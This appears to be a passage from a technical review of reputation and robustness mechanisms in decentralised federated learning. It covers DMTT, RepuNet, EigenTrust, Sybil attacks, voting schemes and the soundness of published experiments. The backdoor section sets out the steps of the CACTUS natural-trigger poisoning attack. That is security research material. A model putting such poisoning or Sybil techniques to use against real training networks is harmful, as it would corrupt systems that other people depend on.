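In DMTT, a neighbour's model must pass three tests before A can use it:

- Its score on A's data is at least 0.6 times the score of A's own model.
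- A's trust in the neighbour's reports about links is at least 0.25.
- Its norm is at most five times that of A's model.

A then selects up to five of the remaining neighbours with the highest combined scores for model, trust, link reliability and communication overhead. It gives its own model half the weight and divides the other half among the selected neighbours' models according to their scores.

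If A's own model scores 0.80, for example, the minimum model score is 0.48:

| Neighbour | Model score | Trust | Norm relative to A's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.0 | Included |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.1 | Included |
| D | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.0 | Excluded for its model score |
| E | 0.78 | 0.10 | 1.0 | Excluded for low trust |
| F | 0.60 | 0.90 | 8.0 | Excluded for its norm |

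If the links are equally good, B gets about 26% of the weight in A's new model and C gets about 24%. D could be an honest neighbour with rare data.

If A always gave its own model half the weight and only B had passed, B would get the other half. It would be safer to cap each neighbour's weight and give any remainder to A's own model. The norm test is also loose. A model that has five times the norm of A's and points in the opposite direction differs from A's by six times A's norm, so with a tenth of the weight it could move A's model by 60% of its norm. DMTT relies on the model score to catch such cases, whereas clipping would limit the damage even if the score failed.

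Only the trust test uses a record of past behaviour. Vaishnav and colleagues calculate the model score and check the norm from scratch each round, so a poisoner that reports its links truthfully keeps a good trust score however often its models fail those two tests. Trust also recovers quickly: with their settings, three truthful reports raise a persistent liar's score from near zero to about 0.27, just above the threshold.

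Raising the trust threshold to 0.5 would require about seven truthful reports. In tests, the higher threshold changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but the attackers lied in every round and never tried to recover.

### Changing neighbours or the aggregation rule

A node can also respond to low scores by changing whom it exchanges models with or how it combines them. Feng and colleagues' moving-target defence does both. In reactive mode, the node acts only when the clustering algorithm finds more than one group among its neighbours' scores. It then drops neighbours outside the thresholds, looks for new ones within them, and picks an aggregation rule at random. In proactive mode, the node reconsiders its neighbours and its rule every round.

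Changing neighbours provided nearly all the benefit against poisoning, and switching the aggregation rule alone did no better than keeping a fixed one. This isn't surprising, because the attackers flipped labels or added random noise, and neither attack targets a particular rule. Switching might help against an attacker that tailors its models to one rule, such as Krum. But the paper describes plain averaging as one of the four possible rules, so a node that chose evenly among them would use it in a quarter of rounds.

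The defence was weak against backdoors, because the scores of honest and malicious neighbours didn't separate clearly enough to trigger the right response.

When A searches for new neighbours, the pseudocode compares scores for every node in the network, but A can score a node only if it has that node's model. Feng and colleagues say their method needs no extra communication, which can be true only if A already receives models from every node.

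The other problem comes from the minimum number of neighbours in proactive mode, which prevents A from becoming isolated. If A has too few, it adds the most similar nodes it isn't linked to without checking them against the thresholds, so it could reconnect to an attacker it has just dropped.

### What exclusion does to the network

Each exclusion changes the paths along which models can spread. If nodes A and B ignore each other, each can still learn from the other's data through a third node. But if two groups reject all of each other's models, they train separately.

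Refusing to serve a neighbour makes a split more likely. In the Purdue mechanism, each time node A refuses to serve node B, the refusal also lowers B's scores for A, so if A misjudges B, the exchange can end in both directions.

He and colleagues show that a group can lose useful information even without attackers. They joined two fully connected groups by a single link and gave one group images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other images of 5 to 9. Under three robust rules, including UBAR, accuracy in the first group reached only about 50%. The node at the end of the link received one unfamiliar model among many familiar ones and discarded it. Clipping preserved some of that model's influence, and accuracy came close to that of plain averaging.

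Adding a second link alone didn't help the robust rules, because nodes also rejected the models that arrived over it. Accuracy under all three rules rose above 50% only when nodes also averaged the models they received in small random batches before applying the rule.

A node with rare data can become isolated in the same way. If its neighbours exclude its model but keep sending it theirs, it can still benefit from them. If they also stop sending their models, it falls back to the local-only baseline, and the network loses whatever it could learn only from that node's data.

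Having few links also makes attackers more powerful. Suppose every node in a group holds the value 0 and wants to estimate the average over all honest nodes. One outside link leads to a second honest group of the same size, and another to an attacker simulating such a group. The first group receives 0s over one link and 1s over the other. The correct average is 0 if the 0s are genuine and 0.5 if the 1s are. The messages are identical in both cases, so He and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can always get the answer right. A reputation score would not help if the attacker simulated the group consistently.

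A node can help keep the network connected by including some neighbours regardless of their scores. In *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (2026), nodes choose most of their peers by similarity and the rest at random. In simulations, two random peers per node were enough to prevent the network from splitting. A could do this safely by clipping the models of its random peers.

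Nodes in *LFHE* (2026) look for new peers among their neighbours' neighbours. If every node has five links, this gives at most 20 candidates, so no node needs a list of the whole network. Before cutting a link to a peer, a node checks whether they share a neighbour, which would leave another path between them. In a network with reputation scores, however, that path is useful only if the nodes along it accept one another's models.

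### DMTT's convergence bound

Vaishnav and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared size of the gradient during training. The gradient is zero where no small change to the model reduces its error to first order, so a low bound means that training comes close to such a point. The bound is the sum of four parts:

- **Starting error**, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows
- **Sampling noise**, which comes from training on random batches and shrinks as more nodes take part
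- **Disagreement between nodes**, which grows with the differences in their data and with sampling noise, and shrinks as connectivity improves
- **Screening errors**, which grow with the weight that attackers still have, the largest norm they can send, and mistakes in the weights of honest nodes

Connectivity here is a number p between 0 and 1 that measures how much one round of averaging reduces disagreement. The disagreement part is proportional to (τ² + σ²)/p², where τ² measures data differences among the nodes that still exchange models and σ² measures sampling noise. (This τ is unrelated to the clipping limit.)

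Excluding neighbours with different data lowers τ² but can also lower p. If p halves, τ² + σ² has to fall by three quarters to compensate, and exclusion doesn't reduce σ². Vaishnav and colleagues state that the reduction in data differences usually outweighs the loss of connectivity, but they don't prove it.

The bound is very sensitive to attackers that survive screening, because it multiplies the square of the screening error by more than 8/η², where η is the learning rate. At the learning rate used in the experiments, 0.01, this factor is over 80,000. A lower learning rate increases the factor, because it slows honest training without reducing what an attacker can add directly to the parameters. The bound is therefore useful only when attackers have almost no weight left, as in the experiments, where they had none.

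The result applies separately to each group of nodes that remains connected and concerns the group's average model on its combined task. It doesn't guarantee that any one node's personalised model will be good, or that the whole network will stay connected.

DMTT's weights may also violate an assumption of the proof. The weights each node assigns add up to 1, as required, but the weights each node receives, including its own, must also add up to 1. If ten nodes each give B a weight of 0.1 and B gives itself 0.5, B receives a total of 1.5. A node that gives itself 0.5 and is selected by no others receives only 0.5. Vaishnav and colleagues suggest making the weights equal in both directions, or recalculating them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which in its usual form sets the weight between two nodes from the number of links each has. They leave unequal weights to future work.

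The proof also assumes that averaging reduces disagreement in every round, an assumption that fails whenever movement or a change of partners temporarily splits a group. The version that allows for screening errors adds the assumption of one gradient step per round, but nodes in the experiments went through their data twice.

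## Sharing scores between nodes, and the lies this invites

A node can also use feedback, the scores that other nodes report to it. Feedback lets A judge a node it has never dealt with, such as a possible replacement for a neighbour it has dropped. It also lets A check its own scores, which may be wrong because A tested a neighbour on too few examples. If A measures a model's accuracy with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the average of eight equally noisy, independent reports has a standard error of about 1 point.

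Honest reports can still mislead A if the reporters' data differ from A's. Feedback is also scarce where A has the least other evidence. In RepuNet, nodes send their scores only to their neighbours, so A receives reports about B only from nodes linked to both. In a full mesh, every other node is linked to both, but A already receives B's model directly. In a ring of four or more nodes, no node is linked to both A and its neighbour B. In a random graph of 25 nodes where each pair has a 20% chance of being linked, two nodes share about one neighbour on average. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues recommend feedback especially for sparse topologies, where their nodes would receive the fewest reports.

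### False praise and slander

RepuNet blends A's own score for a neighbour with the average of the reports:

final score = η × own score + (1 − η) × mean of reported scores

The operator sets η between 0 and 1. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues argue that the reports are trustworthy because only nodes with an active reputation module may send them. That requirement doesn't make them trustworthy, because a malicious node can run the module and change the scores before sending them, or run other software that sends messages in the same format. Their experiments didn't include false reports.

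Suppose A's own score for F is 0.43, the same as the poisoner's score in RepuNet's log one round after it began attacking. A has eight reporters and sets η to 0.5. Honest reporters also give F 0.43, while liars give it 1.0. The table compares RepuNet's mean with the median, a common defence against extreme values.

| Liars among eight reporters | Final score with the mean | Final score with the median |
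|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Five liars raise F's score above RepuNet's usual cut-off of 0.6, even though A has observed the poisoning directly. The median removes the effect of three liars completely, but it does worse than the mean once liars are the majority. A larger η limits the effect of lies more dependably. At η = 0.75, F's score would be only 0.57 even if all eight reporters lied, although honest feedback would also count for less.

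Slander works the same way in reverse, and it is easiest against honest nodes with unusual data. If A and all honest reporters rate such a node at 0.65, two liars among the eight reporters would lower its final score to 0.57, below the cut-off, by reporting 0. A node rated 0.9 would stay above the cut-off until six of them lied.

RepuNet's pseudocode also lets lies spread through honest nodes, because each node sends its neighbours the blended score instead of its own. Suppose every honest node's own score for F stays at 0.43, and each hears from four liars and four honest nodes. As the honest nodes exchange blended scores, those scores rise from 0.57 to 0.62, so four liars are enough to get F accepted. Nodes can prevent this by keeping the two scores separate and sending only the one they measured themselves.

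### Weighting reporters by their own reputation

RepuNet counts all reporters equally. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give more weight to reporters that others trust. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, in which malicious participants, or peers, offer fake files. It works in three steps:

1. Peer i subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones, which gives s_ij.
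2. Peer i replaces negative results with 0 and divides each by the total, so that c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0). The trust it hands out therefore always adds up to 1, and a liar can't multiply its influence by reporting huge scores.
3. The network repeatedly updates every peer's global trust t_j until the values stop changing:

new t_j = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij t_i + a × p_j

The last term gives a fixed share of trust, a, to pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. If there are three of them, p_j is 1/3 for each and 0 for everyone else. In a simulation with 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten iterations.

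The pre-trusted peers are essential. Suppose honest peers mistakenly give a fraction ε of their trust to a malicious group, whose members trust only one another. The group's share of all trust settles at

(1 − a)ε / (a + (1 − a)ε)

With a = 0, the group ends up with all the trust, because a little flows in each time and none flows out. With ε = 0.05, its share falls to 31% at a = 0.1 and to 5% at a = 0.5. The group's size doesn't appear in the formula, so adding members helps only if they win more trust from honest peers.

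In simulations where malicious peers made up as much as 70% of the network but acted individually, about 10% of downloads were fake. Honest mistakes alone accounted for 5%. The simulations assumed that the network calculated trust correctly. In the secure version, several peers calculate each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group making up over 40% of the network could influence the results.

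EigenTrust also assumes that peers who provide good files report honestly. Kamvar and colleagues consider an attack that exploits this assumption, in which some malicious peers share only authentic files and use the trust they earn to promote others that share fakes. A DFL attacker could do the same by having one node send good models and give high scores to another that sends poisoned ones.

EigenTrust fits DFL poorly in two other ways. After step 2, a peer with a bad record and an unknown peer both have a score of 0. Each peer also gets one global score, which doesn't suit nodes with different data. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer could blend the global score with its own, much as RepuNet does.

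### False identities

In the RepuNet example, liars have to outnumber honest reporters by about three to two to get F accepted. A Sybil attack makes this easy, because one operator can supply all the liars. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed that such attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. One remedy is for a trusted agency to certify identities. It would not need to see any models or take part in training, but the network would depend on it to admit members.

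*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that if an attacker can create identities at will, no symmetric reputation function can resist these false identities, known as Sybils. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which node is which. An attacker can then copy the entire network using Sybils that rate one another exactly as the real nodes do. The copy of the most trusted node must receive the same score as the original, because the two have the same place in the pattern.

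The result doesn't apply to a score calculated from one node's viewpoint, because the attacker can't copy that node's position as the observer. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such scores resist Sybils. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers also break the symmetry, by giving some identities special status. But relying on them means that EigenTrust isn't fully distributed, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*.

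Maximum flow is one way to calculate a score from A's viewpoint. It treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe and measures how much trust can flow from A to another node. If A rates C at 0.9, C rates F at 0.3, and no other honest node rates F, then F's score is 0.3. F can create ten Sybils and give them all perfect ratings, but none can score more than 0.3 because all trust from A must pass through the link from C to F.

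Stannat and colleagues show that this protection is incomplete, because the Sybils can still gain a lot in total. In the example, F and its ten Sybils score 0.3 each, or 3.3 together. A cut-off of 0.6 would exclude them all, but if A used the scores only as weights, the eleven nodes would together have more influence than three honest nodes rated 0.9. If C rated F at 0.7, all eleven would pass the cut-off. A could limit their total by calculating the flow to all of them at once, so that they had to share the 0.3 or 0.7.

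*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between making a reputation system general, resistant to Sybils and independent of trusted parties. The simplest choice for a DFL node is to give up some generality by using other nodes' feedback only to decide which nodes to try, then testing those nodes' models itself before averaging them in.

### Colluding neighbours

Attackers can also support one another through the models they send, without reporting any scores. *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) scores neighbours by how far their models are from the median of the received models. Bouhaddi and Adi note that if several attackers send similar models, the models appear consistent and the attackers gain trust.

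Each node therefore checks for three signs together: its neighbours' models are at similar distances from the median, it has high trust in most neighbours, and its loss on its own data is high. A node that finds all three relies mainly on its own model for a fixed number of rounds, and continues to do so if its loss is still high afterwards. Attackers could avoid the test by varying their models slightly. The test could also raise false alarms early in training, when every neighbour starts with a reputation of 1 and even a healthy model has a high loss.

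SybilWall, from *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), treats unusual similarity between neighbours' models as evidence that those neighbours are Sybils. It extends FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning with a server, which assumes that Sybils' models resemble one another more than honest nodes' models do. A server can compare all the models, but in decentralised learning an attacker can spread its Sybils out so that no node sees more than one. SybilWall therefore has nodes gossip information about models, with each node choosing at random what to relay.

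On four datasets, SybilWall was about as accurate as federated learning, and it was the only method tested that was consistently among the best. It greatly slowed backdoor attacks but didn't fully prevent them, and defending against a single attacker remains future work. The method also has to distinguish Sybils from honest nodes that have nearly identical data and may therefore have very similar models.

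### Letting other nodes keep the score

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* has the central model manager, not other participants, judge updates. The updates are anonymous, so the manager can't favour or slander a chosen participant. Randomly assigned participants, called accountability managers, then record the resulting reputation. Each participant has at least three accountability managers, determined by a hash of its pseudonym, so it can't simply choose friendly ones.

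The paper argues that two honest managers are enough if the dishonest ones don't collude, because the honest answers will match and the false ones will differ. It describes collusion as unlikely because participants know one another only by pseudonym. But pseudonyms don't prevent Sybils from colluding, because their operator knows them all. If one attacker controls a fifth of the participants and each participant has three managers, the attacker will control a majority of the managers for about 10% of participants. With seven managers each, this falls to about 3%.

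In one of the paper's two set-ups, the attacker can also choose its pseudonyms, because participants generate their own keys and derive their pseudonyms from them. With three managers, an attacker would need to try only about ten keys to find a pseudonym whose managers it controls. A certifying authority or a random value that participants can't predict would make this harder.

### Checking claims about links

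In DMTT, nodes share claims about which nodes are linked, not scores for models. These claims are easier to check because both nodes on a link can observe it, whereas two honest nodes can disagree about how useful a model is.

Each claim carries a signature and a version number, so A can reject forged or outdated ones. A then gives each remaining claim, or witness, a weight:

witness weight = trust in the source × e^(−ξh)

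Here h is the number of hops the claim has travelled, and ξ sets how quickly distance reduces its weight. A's confidence in a link is the weight of the witnesses who support it divided by the weight of all witnesses. Suppose two witnesses with a trust of 0.9 say that C and D are linked, and three with a trust of 0.2 deny it. If all the claims have travelled equally far, A's confidence is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75, although a simple majority vote would reject the link. To accept the link, A also requires a minimum number of separate witnesses among its direct neighbours.

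Vaishnav and colleagues add a self-inclusion check, which needs no witnesses. If F communicated with A in a round, F's list of neighbours must include A. In their attack, each malicious node listed only other malicious nodes, so its list failed A's check every round and the node lost A's trust.

The check is therefore certain to catch this attack. A more careful attacker could include A in its list and invent other links. It could also send each neighbour a different list, although two neighbours that compared the signed lists would then have proof of the lie. The implementation that Vaishnav and colleagues describe updates trust using the results of the self-inclusion check, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well witness weights work.

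DMTT also assumes a fixed set of nodes with permanent identities, which rules out Sybils and whitewashing. Without this assumption, five new Sybils that each started with a trust of 0.5 could deny the link between C and D and outweigh the two trusted witnesses by 2.5 to 1.8, unless the penalty for uncertainty reduced their trust enough.

### Juries and votes in OpenCLAW-Nexus

Jia and colleagues use a public benchmark of 5,000 images to make nodes' judgements of a model comparable. For each update, at least three evaluators test whether it improves the shared model, each on a different part of the benchmark. A public formula assigns the parts, so evaluators can't choose images that suit them. The majority verdict changes the sender's reputation. This method suits a single common model, but in a network with personalised models, evaluators using a public benchmark could reject a model that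 is very useful to nodes with rare data.

Jia and colleagues assume that a single evaluator is wrong 15% of the time. If three evaluators made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time, but evaluators share a benchmark and often software, so they may make the same mistakes. They may also collude. If a fifth of the evaluators work together, a jury of three has about a 10% chance of a dishonest majority, as three accountability managers do.

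To counter collusion, the system penalises pairs of nodes whose votes are correlated at the 1% significance level. Testing every pair among 1,000 nodes that voted independently would wrongly flag about 5,000 pairs. Honest evaluators also tend to agree because they are judging the same updates, and Jia and colleagues don't explain how the test allows for this.

New identities face a cooldown of 100 cycles, during which they can't coordinate aggregation or take part in votes that require large majorities. Jia and colleagues tested the voting system by adding Sybils to a network of 1,000 honest nodes. They counted a decision to accept or reject a new model as correct if it matched the result on the benchmark. With 300 Sybils, the results were:

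| Voting rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Votes weighted by reputation | 84.2% |
| Equal votes, but each new identity must first solve a five-second computing puzzle (proof of work) | 62.8% |
| Votes weighted by a fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

Reputation weighting clearly did best, while stake weighting did worse than a coin toss. Jia and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to Sybils having almost the minimum weight. But with reputations of 0.5 for Sybils and 0.85 for proven nodes, the 300 Sybils have a total weight of 150 and the honest nodes 850, which gives the Sybils 15% of the vote.

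Vote weight alone can't explain the errors. A new model needs 67% of the vote to be accepted, so if all honest nodes vote correctly, a group with 15% can neither force a bad model through nor block a good one. Even with equal votes, the Sybils would have only 23%, which is still too little to do either.

Mistakes by honest voters could explain the rest. If all the Sybils vote against a good model, weighted voting rejects it when more than 21% of the honest weight is mistakenly against it, while equal voting rejects it when more than 13% of honest nodes make a mistake. That 13% is below the 15% error rate assumed for evaluators, so if ordinary voters are equally fallible, equal voting would often reject good models. This would fit the gap between the first two results, but Jia and colleagues don't report how the honest nodes voted.

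The cooldown makes the result harder to interpret. If it applies to votes that need 67%, the Sybils should have had no votes, and all the errors must have another cause. If it doesn't apply, about 840 Sybils could block every decision, even if honest nodes never made mistakes. At five seconds per puzzle, one processor could create that many identities in 70 minutes, so a puzzle this easy would add little protection.

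The cooldown also doesn't stop whitewashing in training, since new identities can still submit updates. A poisoner whose reputation has fallen to 0.2 can return under a new identity at 0.5 and get two and a half times the weight. In RepuNet, a poisoner at 0.43 could return at 0.6, just high enough to be accepted.

The co-utility scheme removes this gain by starting newcomers at zero. EigenTrust also starts them at zero, but in its simulations peers chose a download source with zero trust 10% of the time so that newcomers could earn trust.

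## Testing a mechanism: what the experiments show

### What a fair test needs

An accuracy figure under attack means little by itself. A fair test runs the mechanism and at least three baselines on the same data, under the same attack:

- Plain averaging, to measure how much damage the attack does
- A robust aggregation rule such as Krum, to check whether a record of past behaviour adds anything to a filter without memory
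- Local-only training, to check whether nodes gain anything by collaborating

A run without attackers is also useful, because rejecting honest neighbours can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) adds an oracle, an ideal defence that is given the identities of the malicious nodes and rejects only their models. No real node could use it, but it shows roughly how much accuracy perfect filtering would preserve.

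The test data affects how hard it is to beat local-only training. DMTT's nodes did well alone because each was tested on examples from its own narrow mix of activities. Jia and colleagues test one common model on 10,000 images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each of their training nodes has only 225 images, so a node would do badly alone and has much more to gain from others.

Tests should assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule. In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) tested a backdoor attack against nine rules. They measured its success rate as the share of inputs with the trigger that honest nodes' models assign to the attacker's chosen class. On a speech dataset, Krum held this rate to 0.5%. The attackers then shrank their updates to at most 1.25 times the size of a normal update, which they estimated from clean data. Their success rate rose to 34% against Krum but fell to 0.7%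 or less against each of the other eight rules. Testing only one version of the attack would have given a misleading ranking of the rules.

Each test also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as a model's starting values. On the PAMAP2 activity data with 50% attackers, the UBAR rule averaged 39.5% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 35 points, so a single run could have made it look either fairly good or useless.

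Finally, experiments should vary data skew, topology and the share of attackers. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) argues that researchers have overestimated the robustness of DFL because many tests use fixed triggers and attackers that don't adapt. Topologies and training settings also differ so much between studies that their results are hard to compare.

### Crude poisoning in small networks

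Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested RepuNet by emulating 10 to 25 nodes on one machine. The nodes trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, with data skew from α = 0.1 to 0.9, and 30% to 60% of them were attackers. The table gives F1 scores for six of the 17 poisoning scenarios, with 30% attackers unless stated otherwise.

| Scenario | With RepuNet, round 8 | Plain averaging, round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: MNIST, full mesh, attack from round 7 | 0.680 | 0.361 |
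| MNIST, ring | 0.682 | 0.402 |
| MNIST, random graph | 0.674 | 0.323 |
| MNIST, full mesh, 60% attackers | 0.414 | 0.158 |
| MNIST, full mesh, attack from round 1 | 0.619 | 0.223 |
| CIFAR-10, full mesh, attack from round 1 (scenario 5.3) | 0.517 | 0.072 |

RepuNet scored higher in 16 of the 17 scenarios, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, even though the study reports no repeated runs.

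The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the two columns come from different rounds. In the base case, the nodes with RepuNet had faced two rounds of attack and the undefended nodes had faced five. The three extra rounds of damage may therefore explain some of the gap. Measuring both in round 11 would have avoided this.

The abstract reports F1 scores above 95% for MNIST and about 76% for CIFAR-10, but the highest scores in the full results table are 68.8% and 53.6%. The abstract's figures may come from later in the 20-round runs, but the paper doesn't say so.

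The study compares RepuNet only with plain averaging, not with any robust aggregation rule, so it can't show whether the four signals and the memory do better than Krum. It also gives no F1 score for a network without attackers, although the undefended network's score of 0.68 under intermittent poisoning suggests that RepuNet's base-case score is close to what an attack-free network would reach.

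The lack of a local-only baseline matters most when 60% of the nodes are attackers. Each node in a ten-node network has about 6,000 handwritten digits on average, and by training on those alone it might at least match the 0.414 it reached with RepuNet.

Feng and colleagues used stronger comparisons to test Sentinel, their filter based on similarity and loss. They ran ten fully connected nodes with and without attackers, and compared Sentinel with Krum and two other robust aggregation rules. When all nodes had similar data and attackers added noise to their models, Sentinel's F1 score was at most 0.04 below that of plain averaging without attackers. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10 when 80% of nodes were attackers.

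Only two of the ten nodes were honest, and they still scored about 0.72, which is impressive. But if Sentinel rejected all the noisy models, each honest node was learning from just one other and might have done almost as well alone. The comparison should therefore include local-only training.

Sentinel's advantage disappeared when the data was skewed. At α = 0.5, Krum performed better than Sentinel against noisy models. When attackers trained on randomly changed labels, Sentinel was among the weakest methods. Feng and colleagues again suspect that it filtered out too many honest nodes.

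### Does collaboration beat training alone?

Vaishnav and colleagues ran a much more demanding comparison for DMTT. They simulated 100 mobile nodes using three random seeds, varied the share of attackers from 10% to 80%, and included three robust aggregation rules and a local-only baseline. DMTT's accuracy never fell below 86.2% on UCI HAR or 82.9% on PAMAP2, while plain averaging stayed near chance.

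On UCI HAR, DMTT stops beating local-only training once attackers reach 40%, contrary to Vaishnav and colleagues' claim that it always does better. Its accuracy was 93.6% with 30% attackers and fell to its lowest point at 70%. At 80% it recovered to 90.8%, still below the 92.7% for local-only training, though that gap is small compared with the variation between seeds.

The claim has better support on PAMAP2, but the margin may be very small. Local-only training's lowest score was 82.3%, and DMTT's was 82.9%. If both occurred at the same attacker share, three seeds are too few to establish a difference of 0.6 points.

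Vaishnav and colleagues attribute the fall on UCI HAR to a shortage of reachable honest neighbours, but the simulation's settings don't fit this explanation well. Each node selects at most five neighbours and can reach about half the area in which the nodes move, so even with 80% attackers it should have nine or ten honest nodes in range.

Poisoned models can't directly explain the fall either, because DMTT gave attackers zero weight in every run. The remaining explanation is the honest neighbours' models, some of which may have suited the node's own data poorly. A node could guard against this by comparing the averaged model with its own on validation data and keeping the better one. The validation set would need to be reasonably large, because on a small one the better score would often be due to chance.

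Each node also has too little test data, only about 15 examples on UCI HAR. The paper's formula for the computation needed to check neighbours' models refers to this test set, so nodes may have used the same examples to choose neighbours and to measure accuracy. If they did, DMTT's scores are too high.

The attack was also very easy to detect. The network for UCI HAR has about 178,000 parameters. If attackers add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each one, the noise alone has a norm of

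10 × √178,000 ≈ 4,200

A new network of this shape has a norm of about 11 with the usual starting values in PyTorch, the software used for the experiments. Training would increase the norm, but hardly by a factor of hundreds. DMTT's limit of five times the node's own norm could therefore have stopped every poisoned model even without a reputation score.

The attackers' lists of neighbours also failed the self-inclusion check in every round. With 30% attackers, average trust reached 0.986 for honest nodes and fell to 0.012 for attackers. A harder test would use attackers that report their links truthfully and send models within the normal spread. Running DMTT in that test with the trust score switched off would show how much the score contributes.

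The results for the robust rules need similar caution. BALANCE scored 53.7% on UCI HAR with 40% attackers and 7.8% with 70%, which is worse than guessing. On PAMAP2, it stayed between 12% and 17% at every attacker share. But BALANCE's default tolerance should have excluded all this noise, and a node that rejected every neighbour would have matched local-only training. The nodes must have averaged in poisoned models, which suggests the version tested differed from the published rule, perhaps by always accepting at least one neighbour.

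At 80% attackers, Krum's accuracy exactly matched that of local-only training on all three seeds. Vaishnav and colleagues say that each node combined its model with that of one honest neighbour, but this would almost certainly have changed the accuracy a little. More likely, each node selected its own model.

Vaishnav and colleagues also ran DMTT on ten nodes in a research cloud, with two seeds. Accuracy was within 7 points of the simulation. The deployment shows that the protocol can run without a coordinator, but 7 points is more than the gap between DMTT and local-only training in most of the UCI HAR tests.

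### Small gains at a large scale

Jia and colleagues ran OpenCLAW-Nexus on 1,000 real nodes across three cloud providers. Of these, 200 were available for training, and the system chose 100 of them each round. A fifth of the nodes reversed the sign of their updates. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, the reputation-weighted average reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for BALANCE and 73.1% for FLTrust, which relies on a server. Without attackers, the same system reached 77.3%, so the attack still lowered its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

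The 1.2-point lead over BALANCE could easily disappear in a second run. These figures are all single estimates, and Jia and colleagues don't claim that the lead is statistically significant. Testing on 10,000 images gives each score a standard error of about 0.45 points, before counting differences between training runs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Biswas and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

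The scores took about 50 rounds to separate good nodes from bad, so a 20-round test like RepuNet's would probably have shown no benefit.

Reputation made a larger difference in the test where the system used it to choose which nodes should train and a fifth of the candidates were unreliable. The table shows the share of successful rounds. A round was successful if it finished on time, the network accepted the resulting model, and the model did not lower accuracy on the public benchmark.

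| How the system chose nodes | Successful rounds |
|---|---|
| Reputation, hardware, load and latency | 91.9% |
| Hardware capability only | 83.1% |
| At random | 71.8% |

The system also outperformed random choice when nodes frequently joined and left, with more than 89% of rounds succeeding compared with 64.2%. However, the same public benchmark determines both reputation and whether a round succeeds. The test therefore shows that the system gets better at satisfying the benchmark, which may not help a node whose data differs from the benchmark's.

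### Backdoors

A backdoor test must measure the attack success rate as well as ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues included a backdoor attack but reported only ordinary accuracy, which can't show whether the backdoor worked.

Feng and Stiller designed CACTUS to use natural triggers, such as a cough in a recording or sunglasses in a photograph. In the speech version, it works as follows:

1. The attacker takes recordings of the word "stop" and makes copies with a cough mixed in. The label is still correct, so the data doesn't look mislabelled.
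2. It runs each pair through its model and records how the cough changes the model's internal representation of the sound.
3. It adds the average change to the representations of other words and trains the model to classify the results as "stop".
4. It sends the trained model to its neighbours in the normal way.

The main tests ran for 20 rounds on ten fully connected nodes with similar data. Three of the nodes were malicious. The table gives attack success rates for four of the nine rules.

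| Rule | Speech | News titles | Malware behaviour | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.4% | 78.2% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Krum | 0.5% | 78.6% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 28.2% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Sentinel | 92.7% | 79.5% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

On speech, the attack lowered average accuracy across the nine rules by only 0.09 points. This helps explain Sentinel's failure, because its loss test uses only ordinary recordings. DMTT's accuracy check would have the same limitation. Feng also led the original Sentinel study, so this isn't an independent test, although he had no obvious reason to make his own method look weak.

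The original study had reported almost perfect protection against backdoors on four of five datasets when nodes had similar data, but it used simpler triggers and only ten rounds. Under plain averaging, CACTUS's success rate on speech data rose from 4% after five rounds to 31% after ten, 82% after 15 and 95% after 20. A slow attack can therefore look weak if the test ends early.

An attack that uses a natural trigger can still be weak. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) presents SABLE, which also uses triggers such as sunglasses. SABLE succeeded against several robust aggregation rules in federated learning with a server, and the paper warns that tests with artificial patches alone can be too optimistic. In Feng and Stiller's DFL tests, however, SABLE's average success rate was 66% on news titles and 0.4% on speech.

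Bouchiha and colleagues tested more defences with fewer attackers. In their main experiments, 15% of the 20 nodes were malicious and each node had ten neighbours. The strongest attack, IBA, optimises its trigger to get past defences. The table gives its success rate on the worst-affected honest node, first with similar data at every node and then with α = 0.5.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, skewed data | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, skewed data |
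|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 78% | 79% | 5% | 84% |
| UBAR | 72% | 81% | 5% | 40% |
| BALANCE | 73% | 86% | 47% | 57% |
| ABALANCE | 90% | 91% | 8% | 37% |

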